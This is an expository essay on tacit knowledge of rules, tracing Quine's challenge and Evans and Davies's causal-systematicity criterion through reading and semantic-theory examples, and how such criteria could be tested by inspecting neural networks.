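# Tacit knowledge of rules: the causal-systematicity criterion and how to test it in neural networks

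## Fitting a rule, being guided by a rule, and Quine's challenge

Tacit knowledge of a rule is a state that guides someone's behaviour as the rule would, even if that person cannot state the rule. Linguists and philosophers took up the notion in the 1960s to describe how speakers relate to the grammar of their own language, since people can speak and understand English without being able to state its rules. It is hard to say how someone with tacit knowledge of a rule differs from someone who gets the same results in another way, such as by consulting a long list of cases. In the 1980s the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies proposed that the difference lies in how the causes of the behaviour are organised. Researchers can now test this proposal in artificial neural networks, whose internal workings they can inspect and alter.

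Anna and Ben read aloud from a set of twelve short words: bat, ban, bit, bin, pat, pan, pit, pin, fat, fan, fit and fin. Anna has learned a sound for each of the seven letters and runs the sounds together in order. Ben has never noticed that the words share letters, and has memorised the shape and pronunciation of each word separately. Recordings of their reading would not show which reader was which, yet it seems plain that Anna reads by rule and Ben from memory. What does that difference consist in? A new word such as "tab" would distinguish them, because Anna could read it from letters she already knows and Ben could not. But if Ben memorises "tab" too, the recordings match again, and a long enough list will cover every word he is ever shown.

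### Conformity and knowledge

A rule, as meant here, is a general statement that fixes a result for every case of some kind. For example, wherever a word has the letter b, its pronunciation has the sound /b/ at that place. Behaviour conforms to a rule when it fits the pattern the rule requires, whatever produces it. Ben conforms to the rule for b in all four of his b-words. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) pointed out in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* that falling bodies conform to the law of falling bodies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist who, in rounding a corner, conforms to a complicated set of equations without needing to know any of them.

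Someone has explicit knowledge of a rule when she can state it. Anna may be able to recite the letter sounds she learned in a phonics lesson, or, like many fluent readers, she may have nothing useful to say about how she reads. If she cannot state the rule for b, but something in her still guides her reading as the rule would, she knows the rule tacitly.

A person can tacitly know a rule without always conforming to it. Anna still knows the rules when a sore throat keeps her silent, or when she is half asleep and reads "pin" as "pit". Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) made this point a foundation of linguistics by separating competence, the speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of it on actual occasions. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan. Speech would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker with no distractions,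 lapses of attention or memory limits.

Conformity is also not sufficient, which is the more troublesome problem. Here are four theories of how to pronounce the twelve words, omitting the instruction to join the sounds in order.

| Theory | Number of rules | Derivation of "bat" |
|---|---|---|
| One entry for each word | 12 | bat |
| One rule for each letter | 7 | b + a + t |
| First letter, then the rest (b, p, f; at, an, it, in) | 7 | b + at |
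| First two letters, then the last (ba, bi, pa, pi, fa, fi; t, n) | 8 | ba + t |

Two theories are extensionally equivalent over a set of cases when they yield the same result for every case in the set. All four theories in the table are extensionally equivalent over the twelve words. They are not equivalent over a larger set that includes "tab", because only the theory with a rule for each letter yields a result for that word. Anna's reading and Ben's reading both conform to all four theories. If conformity were enough for tacit knowledge, Anna and Ben would both tacitly know all four, and there would be no difference between them to explain.

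### Two senses of "tacit"

The word "tacit" has another well-known use, which comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that there are things we know but cannot tell, and his leading examples are skills. A cyclist can keep riding even though she may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Recognition works the same way. Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

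Polanyi explains tacit knowledge in terms of attention. When we exercise a skill, we attend to the whole performance by relying on our awareness of its parts, and if we turn our full attention to the parts, the performance breaks down. The knowledge is tacit because of its role in awareness, and it need not be unconscious. Polanyi allowed that this background awareness ranges from fully conscious to inaccessible to consciousness.

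This account does not require the cyclist to know a rule, let alone one particular rule among several that would describe her riding equally well. Chomsky, by contrast, held that every speaker has internalised a generative grammar, an explicit system of rules that assigns each sentence a description of its structure. The speaker is not aware of these rules and may be unable to become aware of them, and her reports about her own knowledge may be wrong.

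One of Chomsky's illustrations is the sentence "I had a book stolen". Few hearers notice that it has at least three readings: someone stole a book from me, I got someone to steal a book, or I had almost succeeded in stealing one. A little context brings out each reading, and Chomsky argued that hearers learn nothing new about English from that context. Another illustration is a pair of sentences that look alike, "I persuaded John to leave" and "I expected John to leave". They differ in how their meaning changes when the embedded clause is made passive. Expecting a specialist to examine John is the same as expecting John to be examined by a specialist, but persuading a specialist to examine John is different from persuading John to be examined by a specialist. Chomsky admitted that his own earlier sketches of English grammar had missed this distinction, even though speakers who had never heard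 of it already respected it.

Chomsky held that speakers have internalised the rules of a generative grammar, but he insisted that the grammar is not a model of a speaker or a hearer, and that the derivation of a sentence does not describe the steps by which anyone produces or understands it. He thought a good model of language use would include the grammar as a component, but that the grammar does not determine how that model works. This leaves open what makes it true that a speaker has internalised these rules and not some others. The same question remains when Chomsky later changes his vocabulary and writes that speakers "cognize" their grammar.

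### Quine's challenge

To illustrate the difference between fitting a rule and being guided by it, Quine imagined boys at two Danish schools learning English. One school uses an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the other uses a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars determine the same infinite set of well-formed sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys ("fitting" is Quine's word for conformity), but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the behaviour of native English speakers, although neither guides them.

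For Quine, a rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour truly, and to guide behaviour it must also cause it. He then added a further condition, that the person must know the rule and be able to state it. The Danish boys' rules cause what they say, and the boys can readily state them, so the parable doesn't show whether a rule could cause behaviour without the person being able to state it. Suppose, however, that neither Anna nor Ben can say anything about letters. It is still quite plausible that what happens inside Anna when she reads "bat" overlaps with what happens when she reads "bin", in a way that has no counterpart in Ben. The causes of their reading would then differ even though neither could state more than the other, and Quine's definition of guidance cannot capture that difference.

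Quine saw that Chomsky wanted something between merely fitting a rule and being guided by an explicit rule, as in a schoolroom, and he disputed only part of this view. He accepted that speakers must have some recursive habit for building sentences, since they can produce endlessly many of them. He thought it too uncontroversial to count as a claim that people have not learned each sentence separately. But he disputed that a speaker unconsciously prefers one system of rules to another, equally unconscious system that is extensionally equivalent to it.

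Quine replies that it would not help Chomsky if the rival systems were always too clumsy for anyone to have in mind. If only one system is manageable, the grammarian can pick the simplest rules that mark out the right sentences, as grammarians always did, and talk of rules in the speaker's head adds nothing to that task. Such talk has content only if there are rival systems that differ appreciably and are comparably manageable. Axiom systems in mathematics give reason to expect such rivals.

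Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, restate the premise more strongly. They say that any theory with a finite set of axioms has infinitely many finite axiomatisations, so if English has one finite grammar, it has infinitely many. This is correct, but most of the extra grammars are trivial variants that add a redundant rule or join two rules with "and". Quine's problem is more interesting because he asks for rival grammars that someone might really use.

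Quine argued that if it makes sense to say that one system guides a speaker and an equivalent one does not, the difference must show up in her dispositions to observable behavior. Her judgments about which strings of words are well formed cannot reveal it, because equivalent systems agree on all of them. Quine's schematic example is a sentence ABC, which one grammar divides into AB and C and another into A and BC. An investigator could ask the speaker which division is hers, but he does not yet understand what it means to ask whether the "real" parts are AB and C, and her answer cannot explain it to him. The same problem arises if he asks Anna whether "bat" is really b and at, or ba and t.

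Quine left open whether the challenge could be met, and twice suggested that the relevant dispositions might be dispositions to make or accept certain transformations or inferences and not others. Chomsky's examples from 1965 already look like evidence of this sort. A grammar that gave "persuade" and "expect" the same structure would not explain how they behave under the passive, even if it generated the right set of sentences. Chomsky marked this difference by saying that a grammar weakly generates a set of sentences and strongly generates a set of structural descriptions. He thought weak generation was of rather marginal interest to linguistics.

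This reply rules out grammars that assign the wrong structures, but it doesn't decide between two systems of rules that agree about every structural description and reach those descriptions differently. One system might use a general rule where the other uses a separate rule for each verb. Even if a theory must also get the judgments about paraphrase and ambiguity right, more than one theory will fit all the cases. That may be why the objection has kept coming back. Slezak (2007) calls it the most persistent objection to the psychological reality of grammars and finds it in Stephen Stich in 1972, in John Searle in 1980, and in the work of Michael Devitt.

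### What the challenge asks for

Quine asks two questions without clearly separating them. The first is what it would be for one of two equivalent grammars, and not the other, to guide a speaker who can state neither. The second is what would count as evidence that it does. Johnson and Lepore divide the second question into how there could be such evidence, which is how Davies understood the challenge, and whether there is any. They imagine a world in which speakers under hypnosis immediately write down a particular grammar. Such a world would show that evidence is possible, but not that we have any. They think the question of whether we have evidence is harder and closer to what Quine intended.

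The definition has to come before either kind of evidence, and an example from Quine illustrates why. The psychologist S. S. Stevens spent years asking people whether one sound was twice as high or half again as loud as another, and their answers bore a regular, though not linear, relation to the physical measurements. Quine was impressed but did not know what to make of the regularity. It might come from a shared error in estimating physical frequency and volume, or from a shared experience together with a shared understanding of the words "twice as high". If an experiment on tacit rules gave equally orderly results, we would not know what they measured until we had defined tacit knowledge of a rule.

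One definition says that to know a grammar is to be in a computational state with a certain functional role. In *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, Balcarras argues that anyone who meets this definition for one grammar also meets it for many others that disagree with it, so no single grammar is the one she knows. If he is right, the definition fails to answer Quine's challenge. A better definition has to distinguish between theories that agree on every case. Evans and Davies tried to do this using causal structure, which is much easier to examine in a machine than in a person.

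### The parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation built from many copies of one simple step. Its units each hold a number, called an activation. The units stand in layers, and every connection from a unit in one layer to a unit in the next has a weight, which is also a number. To find the activation of a unit, the computer multiplies each activation in the layer below by the weight on its connection, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

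activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

A common choice for f leaves positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero.

Two small networks can map the twelve words to their sounds in different ways. Both have seven input units, one for each letter, and seven output units, one for each sound. Each letter occurs in only one position in these words, so the networks don't need to represent order. For "bat", the inputs b, a and t are 1 and the rest are 0. In the first network, a connection of weight 1 runs from each letter to its sound, and there is nothing else. The second network has twelve units between the letters and sounds, one for each word. The unit for "bat" has connections of weight 1 from b, a and t, and a constant of −2. When the word is "bat", its sum is 3 − 2 = 1. Any other word contains at most two of these letters, so the sum is zero or less and the unit stays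 at 0. Connections of weight 1 then run from the "bat" unit to its three sounds. The two networks give identical outputs on all twelve words, though one resembles Anna and the other Ben.

A training program usually sets the weights. It starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and measures the error, which is the distance between the network's outputs and the correct ones. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many times. In the simplest form of training, the error depends only on the outputs. Both networks for the twelve words have an error of zero, so this measure does not distinguish between them. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still change with every input.

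Large language models use a design called the transformer. The program splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts that add their results to the vectors. The attention part carries information from one position in the text to another. For each position, it scores that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and combines information from those positions in those proportions. The feed-forward part is a small, ordinary neural network with one middle layer of units, and it works on each position separately. The model uses the final vector at the last position to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. An experimenter who has the model's weights can record any of these numbers while it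 runs, or overwrite them and let the calculation continue.

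## The criterion: causes in the system mirror derivations in the theory

Evans gave his answer in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), a reply to the philosopher Crispin Wright's version of Quine's challenge. The paper starts with a language that has ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. A sentence is any predicate followed by any name, so there are 100 sentences. The name a stands for John and b for Harry. F applies to whatever is bald and G to whatever is happy, so "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, and "Gb" is true if and only if Harry is happy.

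A theory of meaning for this language has to state the condition under which each sentence is true. A listiform theory has 100 axioms (basic rules), one for each sentence. An articulated theory, which derives many results from a few general rules, needs only 20. Ten of its axioms give the bearers of the names, and the other ten cover the predicates. Under the axiom for F, a sentence that joins F to a name is true if and only if the bearer of that name is bald. We derive the condition for "Fa" by combining this axiom with the axiom for a. The two theories agree on all 100 sentences, so they are a small example of Quine's problem.

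We can imagine two people who differ as the theories do. A traveller memorises a phrase book that lists the 100 sentences with their translations, and never notices that any of the sentences share parts. A native speaker knows what each name and predicate means. Both understand every sentence in the language. Evans had to explain what makes it true that the traveller knows the list and the native speaker knows the articulated theory.

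### Full-blooded dispositions

Evans suggested that tacit knowledge of the articulated theory is a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out the definitions in symbols. In words, a speaker tacitly knows that a stands for John if, for any predicate Φ that she tacitly knows applies to exactly the things that are ψ, she is disposed to judge, on hearing the sentence Φa, that it is true if and only if John is ψ. Similarly, she tacitly knows that F applies to bald things if, for any name whose bearer she tacitly knows, she is disposed to judge that F joined to that name is true if and only if the bearer is bald.

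The traveller seems to satisfy these definitions too. Whenever he hears a sentence containing a, he correctly judges what condition John must meet for it to be true. If a disposition is only a fact about what someone would do in various circumstances, he has every disposition that the native speaker has. Evans therefore used "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense, in which having a disposition means being in an underlying state that causes the behaviour. Tacit knowledge of the articulated theory then requires 20 such states. Two of them help cause the speaker's reaction to any given sentence, and each helps cause the reactions to ten sentences. Tacit knowledge of the listiform theory requires 100 states, each causing the reaction to a single sentence, and these are the only ones the traveller has.

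Wright complained that the definitions are circular, since Evans explains knowledge of names in terms of knowledge of predicates and knowledge of predicates in terms of knowledge of names. He granted that the circularity reflects something true, namely that to understand a name is to be able to understand sentences that contain it, provided one understands the rest of the sentence. But he expected a description of a disposition to specify what it is a disposition to do, and in what circumstances, without relying on other dispositions that have to be specified in the same way.

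The circularity is a minor problem if the dispositions are causes, because we can define all twenty states together. The speaker has ten states n₁ to n₁₀ and ten states p₁ to p₁₀, such that nᵢ and pⱼ jointly cause the right judgment about the sentence made from the i-th name and the j-th predicate. This definition mentions only sentences, judgments and causes, so we can apply it without first understanding what it is to know a name.

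### The mirror constraint

Davies generalized Evans's requirement into what he called the mirror constraint. Wherever a theory uses one rule to derive many results, a system that tacitly knows the theory must have one state or mechanism that helps to produce all the corresponding behaviour. The shared rule is a derivational common factor, and the shared state or mechanism is the matching causal common factor. Johnson and Lepore locate the constraint in Davies's book *Meaning, Quantification, Necessity* (1981) and his paper *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory: Can a 5% Difference Matter?* (1987).

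To put this in symbols, call the step from an input to an output a transition. For a reader, it is the step from a written word to its pronunciation. For each rule r in the theory, let D(r) be the set of cases whose derivation uses r:

D(r) = {c : the derivation of the result for c uses r}

The constraint requires that

for every rule r, there is a state or mechanism m such that, for every case c in D(r), m contributes to the transition for c.

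The order of the quantifiers matters. Anna, who reads by letters, has one mechanism for b that contributes to her reading of "bat", "ban", "bit" and "bin". Ben has a different state or mechanism for each word. If the criterion said "for every case, there is a state or mechanism that contributes", Ben would satisfy it, and so would anyone else who read the words correctly.

The causal common factor has to take Ben from the letter b to the sound /b/, as the rule for b does in a derivation. His lungs also contribute to his reading of all four b-words, as do his eyes, which register the same shape at the start of each, and his lips, which close in the same way to make the sound. None of these links the letter to the sound, so contributing to all four readings isn't enough.

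The formula also runs in only one direction, and taken alone it would let Anna tacitly know the list of twelve whole words. Each rule in that list applies to one word, and something in Anna contributes to her reading of "bat". For the match to hold in the other direction too, the state for a rule must operate in the cases that use the rule and in no others. It must also be separate from the states for other rules, so that one could change while the others stayed the same. Anna has no such state for "bat". Her states for b, a and t jointly serve only that word, but she could not lose the trio without losing at least one of its members, and with it her ability to read some other words. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, builds both directions into her restatement of Davies's account, which she calls the best available. She requires a separate element in the person for each proposition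 of the theory, and an overall pattern of causes that duplicates the theory's logical pattern.

Davies calls what Anna has and Ben lacks "causal systematicity". A process is causally systematic relative to a pattern when one causal common factor helps to produce all the transitions that fit the pattern. The same reader can therefore be systematic relative to one pattern but not another. For example, a child might sound out first letters by rule and remember the rest of each word whole. She would tacitly know the rule for b, but no rule for a or t.

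Wright thought that a theorist interested in causes did not need the articulated theory. She could keep the list of 100 axioms and add remarks such as "some single state is involved in the speaker's competence with every sentence containing a", which would describe the causal structure without mentioning meaning. According to the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), the philosopher Alexander Miller answered a related worry by arguing that a theory that has to deliver the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms mention. A more direct reply is that Wright's remarks omit what the shared state does. A state involved in all ten a-sentences might only keep the speaker's attention on them. The state Evans had in mind makes each of her ten judgments a judgment about John, and adding that to the remark would restate the axiom for a.

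Wright also saw no reason to expect a separate state for each axiom. He thought of the theorist as a designer who writes a program that would guide a pigeon home and then asks how a physical device might embody it. The parts of the device need not correspond to the lines of the program. This is a plausible account of how engineers build machines, but if a device may embody a program in any way at all, a machine that looks up each answer in a table might embody the articulated theory. Nothing would then distinguish it from a machine that derives the answers. Wright wrote that the notion of embodying information urgently needed clarification. The mirror constraint is one way to clarify it, because it rules out the lookup table as an embodiment of the articulated theory.

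### Syst and List

Davies gives a reading example like Anna and Ben's, but with rounder numbers. The task is to pronounce three-letter strings, with five possible letters for each position. There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 strings, and 15 letter-sound rules cover them all. Each derivation uses three rules, and each rule appears in 25 derivations because there are 5 × 5 ways to fill the other two positions.

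One of Davies's characters, Syst, has a mechanism for each of the 15 rules. The other, List, has a separate link from each string to its pronunciation. They pronounce all 125 strings identically, but the sizes of D(r) show how differently the theories they know are built:

| Theory | Number of rules | Cases that use each rule | Rules used in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans's language, listiform | 100 | 1 | 1 |
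| Evans's language, articulated | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Strings, as List knows them | 125 | 1 | 1 |
| Strings, as Syst knows them | 15 | 25 | 3 |

Suppose now that each of List's links contains three small instructions, one per letter, instead of a bare pronunciation, so that the instruction for initial b occurs in 25 places. List still fails the constraint for that rule, because he has 25 similar states where the constraint requires one state with 25 effects. The 25 copies do exactly what the single mechanism in Syst does, but someone could alter one copy and leave the other 24 alone, which is impossible in Syst.

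### Carrying out a rule without stating it

Syst can meet the constraint whether or not he contains a statement of his rules. A clerk inside him might keep 15 cards, one of which reads "initial b: say /b/", and fetch three of them for every string. The card for b would then help to cause 25 pronunciations, so it would be a causal common factor and Syst would meet the constraint. A system of this kind is rule-explicit. Syst might instead have a component that produces /b/ whenever b comes first, much as a coin-sorting machine drops small coins through a small hole without containing any sentence about coins. Davies calls such a component a transition mediator. A system that works this way is rule-implicit, and it meets the constraint equally well.

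In any system, some rules have to work in the second way. A card does nothing until something reads it and acts on it. If acting on a card required another card with instructions for reading cards, that card would require yet another, and the clerk would never make a sound. So some mechanism has to respond to the marks on a card simply because of how the mechanism is built.

So whether a system states its rules is a separate question from whether it has general rules. List could be rule-explicit, with 125 cards in a drawer. A system could even contain a card for every general rule and fail the constraint for all of them, if it didn't use the cards to produce its pronunciations. Unlike Quine's idea of guidance, the criterion doesn't require the rule-follower to be able to state the rule. This is an advantage, and it makes the criterion usable on machines. In the simpler of the two small networks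 for Anna's twelve words, for example, the connection from b to /b/ is a transition mediator. Davies nevertheless denied that neural networks can acquire tacit knowledge, while Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that large language models can.

An example from Heal shows how weak the constraint is. Suppose you could disconnect your own heart, feed it pretend inputs, and use its responses to predict how other people's hearts would respond to climbing stairs. The heart's size, its layout and the resilience of its muscle each contribute separately to your predictions. If one of these features changed, a whole class of predictions would change and the others would stay the same. A good theory of the heart would have an axiom for each feature, so the causes of your predictions mirror the derivations in the theory. By Davies's criterion, you have tacit knowledge of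 a theory of the heart because you have a heart you can use in this way.

Heal pointed out two oddities in this case. If you have a theory of something by carrying a specimen of it, the theory can hardly be false as long as the specimen resembles the others, and it makes no sense to say that you have forgotten part of the theory. She concluded that anything with the right pattern of causes counts as a vehicle of tacit knowledge, whatever its form. That seems to be the correct reading of Davies, though it leaves open whether a state that requires so little should be called knowledge.

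### Evidence from learning and loss

Evans thought that a difference in inner causes would also show up in observable behaviour, as Quine had demanded, if we looked at how people acquire and lose their abilities as well as how they use the words they already know. A speaker with the 20 states should be able to understand new sentences once she has met their parts in other sentences. If she stops understanding one sentence through forgetfulness or brain damage, she should tend to lose others that share a part with it. If she lost a name, she would lose ten sentences, and if she lost a name and a predicate, she would lose nineteen, since one sentence contains both. A speaker with the 100 states should not understand a new sentence just because she has met its parts, and should be able to lose sentences one at a time.

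These predictions are precise enough to answer the question that Quine thought made no sense, whether "bat" is really b and at, or ba and t. We could test four learners whose causes mirror the four theories of Anna's twelve words. We would first teach each of them to read only "bat" and "pin", and see which other words they can read. Later, when they know all twelve words, we would knock out one of the states they use for "bat".

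| Learner's theory | New words after "bat" and "pin" | Words lost with one rule used for "bat" |
|---|---|---|
| One entry for each word | none | bat |
| One rule for each letter | ban, bit, bin, pat, pan, pit | four for b, six for a, six for t |
| First letter, then the rest | bin, pat | four for b, three for "at" |
| First two letters, then the last | ban, pit | two for "ba", six for t |

The learner who divides "bat" after the b can combine b with "in" to make "bin", and p with "at" to make "pat". The learner who divides it before the t can combine "ba" with n to make "ban", and "pi" with t to make "pit". Although they have had the same lessons and will sound exactly alike once they have learned all twelve words, they generalise to different words before then. This difference is an observable disposition of the kind Quine required, so an investigator would not have to ask the learner about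 the real parts of "bat".

The difference between Syst and List grows with the number of strings. In favourable conditions, Syst could learn all 125 strings from five that between them contained every letter in every position, while List would have to be taught all 125. If a single state in Syst fails, he has trouble with 25 strings, while List loses only one string when a link fails. List could also lose 25 strings through 25 separate accidents. But if he lost 25 at random, the chance that they would be all the strings with a particular letter in a particular position is less than one in a trillion trillion, so coincidence is not a serious explanation for that pattern.

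Evidence from acquisition still has two limits. First, it concerns the learner's past. Someone can learn to read by sounding out letters and later come to recognise whole words, and how she once handled new words then tells us little about how she now reads familiar ones. Second, a learner with a list might read a new word by analogy. On seeing "bin" for the first time, Ben might notice that it starts like "bat" and ends like "pin", and work out a pronunciation from those two words. His ability to draw analogies would be a common factor in everything he read this way, but he would have no state that served b in particular.

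Wright observed that philosophers who constructed theories of meaning for parts of English relied on intuitions about what sentences mean and used no data about how speakers acquire or lose their understanding. They took the categories of name and predicate more or less from the logician Gottlob Frege. If Evans was right, this was a strange method, because nobody could tell from intuitions about meaning alone which categories correspond to states of speakers. Wright took this as a reason to doubt Evans's account of the project, but it could equally be a reason to collect the data.

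### Revision and the twenty-first axiom

Beliefs that depend on the same tacit premise should also change together, which Heal mentions as a further kind of evidence in her account of Davies's view. Suppose Syst hears a speaker from another region pronounce initial b as /v/, and adopts that pronunciation in one string. If he has changed the mechanism for initial b, his pronunciation of the other 24 strings will change too, including any he has not heard the speaker say. When List corrects an entry, his other entries don't change. The same is true of the phrase-book speaker. If he learns that "Fa" is about Harry and not John, he will still take "Ga" to be about John until someone corrects that entry too.

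Revision became important to Davies because of a puzzle about how Evans counted the axioms. The articulated theory in Evans's paper has 21 axioms, not 20. (Wright calls it T2, and *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* uses T3 for the version with 20.) Ten axioms again give the bearers of the names. The ten predicate axioms specify only which things each predicate applies to, for example that an object satisfies F if and only if it is bald. Under the last axiom, a sentence that combines a predicate with a name is true if and only if the bearer of the name satisfies the predicate. Without it, the other 20 axioms give no truth conditions. In the theory with 20 axioms, each predicate axiom has its own copy of this principle built in.

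Evans nevertheless wrote that tacit knowledge of his theory requires 20 states, which leaves no state for the axiom about combination. Wright asked why. He answered that anyone who has the dispositions Evans defined for all the names and predicates is already disposed to judge every whole sentence correctly, so the axiom appears redundant, although the theory would not work without it. Wright could think of no plausible change to Evans's definitions that would give the axiom its own disposition, and concluded that Evans had failed to interpret the theory's axioms satisfactorily.

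The five per cent difference in Davies's subtitle is the difference between 20 axioms and 21. The mirror constraint gives this difference a clear meaning. The combination axiom is used in the derivation of every sentence, so for this axiom D(r) is the whole language. A speaker who tacitly knows the 21-axiom theory must have a single state that performs the combination in her understanding of all 100 sentences. A speaker who tacitly knows the 20-axiom theory has ten separate states, each of which performs it for one predicate. Both speakers have the same dispositions concerning whole sentences, so the extra disposition Wright was looking for does not exist. The extra axiom adds a claim about how many separate states underlie those shared dispositions.

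Learning does not seem to show which speaker we have, because in either case a speaker who meets a new predicate in one sentence can then use it with all ten names. Loss does not help much either. Without the combining state, a speaker with the larger theory would understand none of the 100 sentences, but the same would be true if everything else had failed. The language has no other use for the names and predicates that could show whether her knowledge of them had survived.

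Davies proposed using patterns of revision to tell the two speakers apart. Suppose the community starts to use its sentences to talk about yesterday, so that "Fa" is now true if and only if John was bald yesterday. A speaker hears a few of these new uses of "Fa" and adjusts. If she adjusts a single state for combination, she will immediately take "Gb" to mean that Harry was happy yesterday, and she will reinterpret the other 98 sentences in the same way. If she has a separate state for each predicate, a single adjustment can affect only the ten sentences that contain F. A change that spreads from one sentence to all 100 therefore favours the theory with 21 axioms, provided that a single adjustment produced it. A change that spreads to only ten is compatible with either theory, because a speaker with 21 states might instead decide that F itself has come to mean "was bald yesterday".

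### When the pattern misleads

The evidence from loss can mislead more seriously, because mechanisms that work separately may fail together. Suppose List stores his links in order of first letter, in neighbouring patches of brain tissue. A small injury could destroy the links for all 25 strings that begin with b and spare the rest. His reading would then look like Syst's after the loss of one rule, even though he had used a separate mechanism for each string. Further injuries would distinguish him from Syst, since no small injury would remove all the strings that end in t.

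Davies constructed an example in which that remedy fails. As *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* recounts it, a speaker has the listiform theory represented inside him and stores the meanings of the 100 sentences in a memory with ten rows and ten columns. Each row corresponds to a name and each column to a predicate. The memory cells need two nutrients to keep working, one of which travels along the rows and the other along the columns. If a cell loses either one, the speaker forgets the sentence stored in it. A blockage in the row for "John" therefore makes him forget every sentence about John, and a blockage in the column for "bald" makes him forget every sentence about being bald. However often the supply fails, the losses will match the pattern expected from the articulated theory.

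He does not tacitly know that theory, and the mirror constraint explains why if we consider what the common factor does. The nutrient supply to the John row is a common cause of his understanding of ten sentences, but only in the way that Ben's lungs are a common cause of Ben's reading. It would nourish the row equally well if the cells contained telephone numbers. Davies's diagnosis was that the causal structure is insensitive to the information stored in it. If the speaker learns that "Fa" is about Harry, he changes one cell, and the nutrients do not change the other nine.

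*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why there could not be a similar trick for revision. It seems there could be. Suppose we add to the memory a search-and-replace procedure that, whenever the speaker changes "John" to "Harry" in one cell, makes the same change in the rest of the row. His revisions would then follow the pattern of the articulated theory, though his understanding of each sentence would still depend on a separate cell. Because the procedure is sensitive to what the cells contain, this speaker has more in common with the native speaker than the one who had only the nutrients. But the sensitivity lies in how he updates his memory, and the constraint concerns the states he uses to understand a sentence. We could detect the difference by stopping the procedure halfway along the row, or by changing a cell directly and testing him before the procedure ran.

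Each of these tests requires some knowledge of how the speaker works inside. Evans thought that a neurophysiological explanation of comprehension would settle which theory a speaker tacitly knows, and that patterns of learning and loss were good evidence in the meantime. Wright disagreed, because he thought those patterns would determine which neurophysiological explanation we accepted. Wright's view was reasonable for an intact brain in 1986, when nobody could trace a judgment about John back to the cells that produced it. But the speaker with the nutrient-fed memory is a counterexample to it as a general principle. His losses fit the articulated theory perfectly, even though he has a list. To discover the list, someone would have to trace the process from his hearing a sentence to his judging when it is true, and find that it passes through a single cell.

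## Is a state that meets the criterion a state of knowledge?

Evans called the native speaker's twenty states tacit knowledge, but he did not think they were ordinary knowledge, or even beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all sides agree that knowledge of a grammar, if people have it, is importantly different from ordinary knowledge, but they disagree about whether the difference is large enough to make the word "knowledge" misleading. If Anna knows the rule for b, we can explain her reading by citing something she knows, as we do when we explain her catching a train. Otherwise, the mechanism for b still explains her reading, but in the way that a reflex explains a blink.

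### Beliefs have many uses

Evans's argument starts from a rat that avoids a certain food after being sick from eating it. A person who believes a food is poisonous can act on that belief in many ways, depending on what else she believes and wants. In Wright's version of the example, she might keep the food away from her family, take tiny daily doses to build up a tolerance, or eat just enough to be too ill for an appointment. The rat only avoids the food, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to the fact that it got sick from the food and now avoids it.

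Like the rat's state, the native speaker's state for the name a has only one use, which is to help produce judgments about what sentences containing a mean. Her judgment about a whole sentence, however, can be used to lie, to agree or to decide to say nothing. Wright asked what desire leads her to use the axiom for a in this one way, and how she would use it if she wanted something else, but he could find no answer.

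He also considered whether speakers might intend to follow the axioms instead of believing them. Intentions look less flexible than beliefs, since the intention to avoid a food normally results in avoiding it. But people can carry out an intention badly, notice the failure and try another way. It is hard to see what would count as a misguided attempt to follow the axiom for *a*. If the intention belongs to a convention, the speaker also needs beliefs about what other speakers will do, which raises the original problem about beliefs again.

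One objection is that a lot of ordinary knowledge also has few uses, such as the philosopher John Campbell's example of knowing the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright answered that this knowledge still leads to different behaviour when a person's other beliefs and desires change, even if the occasions are rare. That seems right. If I wanted to annoy someone, I could use my knowledge of the plot to spoil the ending, but I couldn't use my axiom for "John" to act on that desire.

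### Isolation from inference

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used the word "subdoxastic" for psychological states that help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of his examples comes from the vision researcher Bela Julesz, who showed each eye a copy of the same random pattern of dots. When he shifted a patch of one copy sideways, people saw the patch float in front of the rest or sink behind it. They believed that some dots looked nearer than others, but could not say why. Something in them had registered the difference between the two images, though they had no belief about it.

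Stich thought two features distinguish beliefs from states like this. We can normally become conscious of a belief and report it if someone asks, and we can combine it with almost any other belief to reach new conclusions. The stored rules of a grammar lack both features. Suppose r is one of the rules you use in understanding English, and you come to believe that if r, then Chomsky is mistaken. You would probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken if you also believed r, but you won't if r is merely stored in whatever mechanism handles your English.

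A less clear-cut case persuaded Stich that he needed both features. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but did not notice the pupils. Some might have noticed if asked, so the information was not completely inaccessible to them. Stich still thought it more natural to say that the question would make them form a belief than that it would reveal one they already had. If a man had noticed that her earlobes looked bigger too, but had not noticed her pupils, he would not have concluded that several of her features were bigger, as he would have if he had believed that her pupils were bigger.

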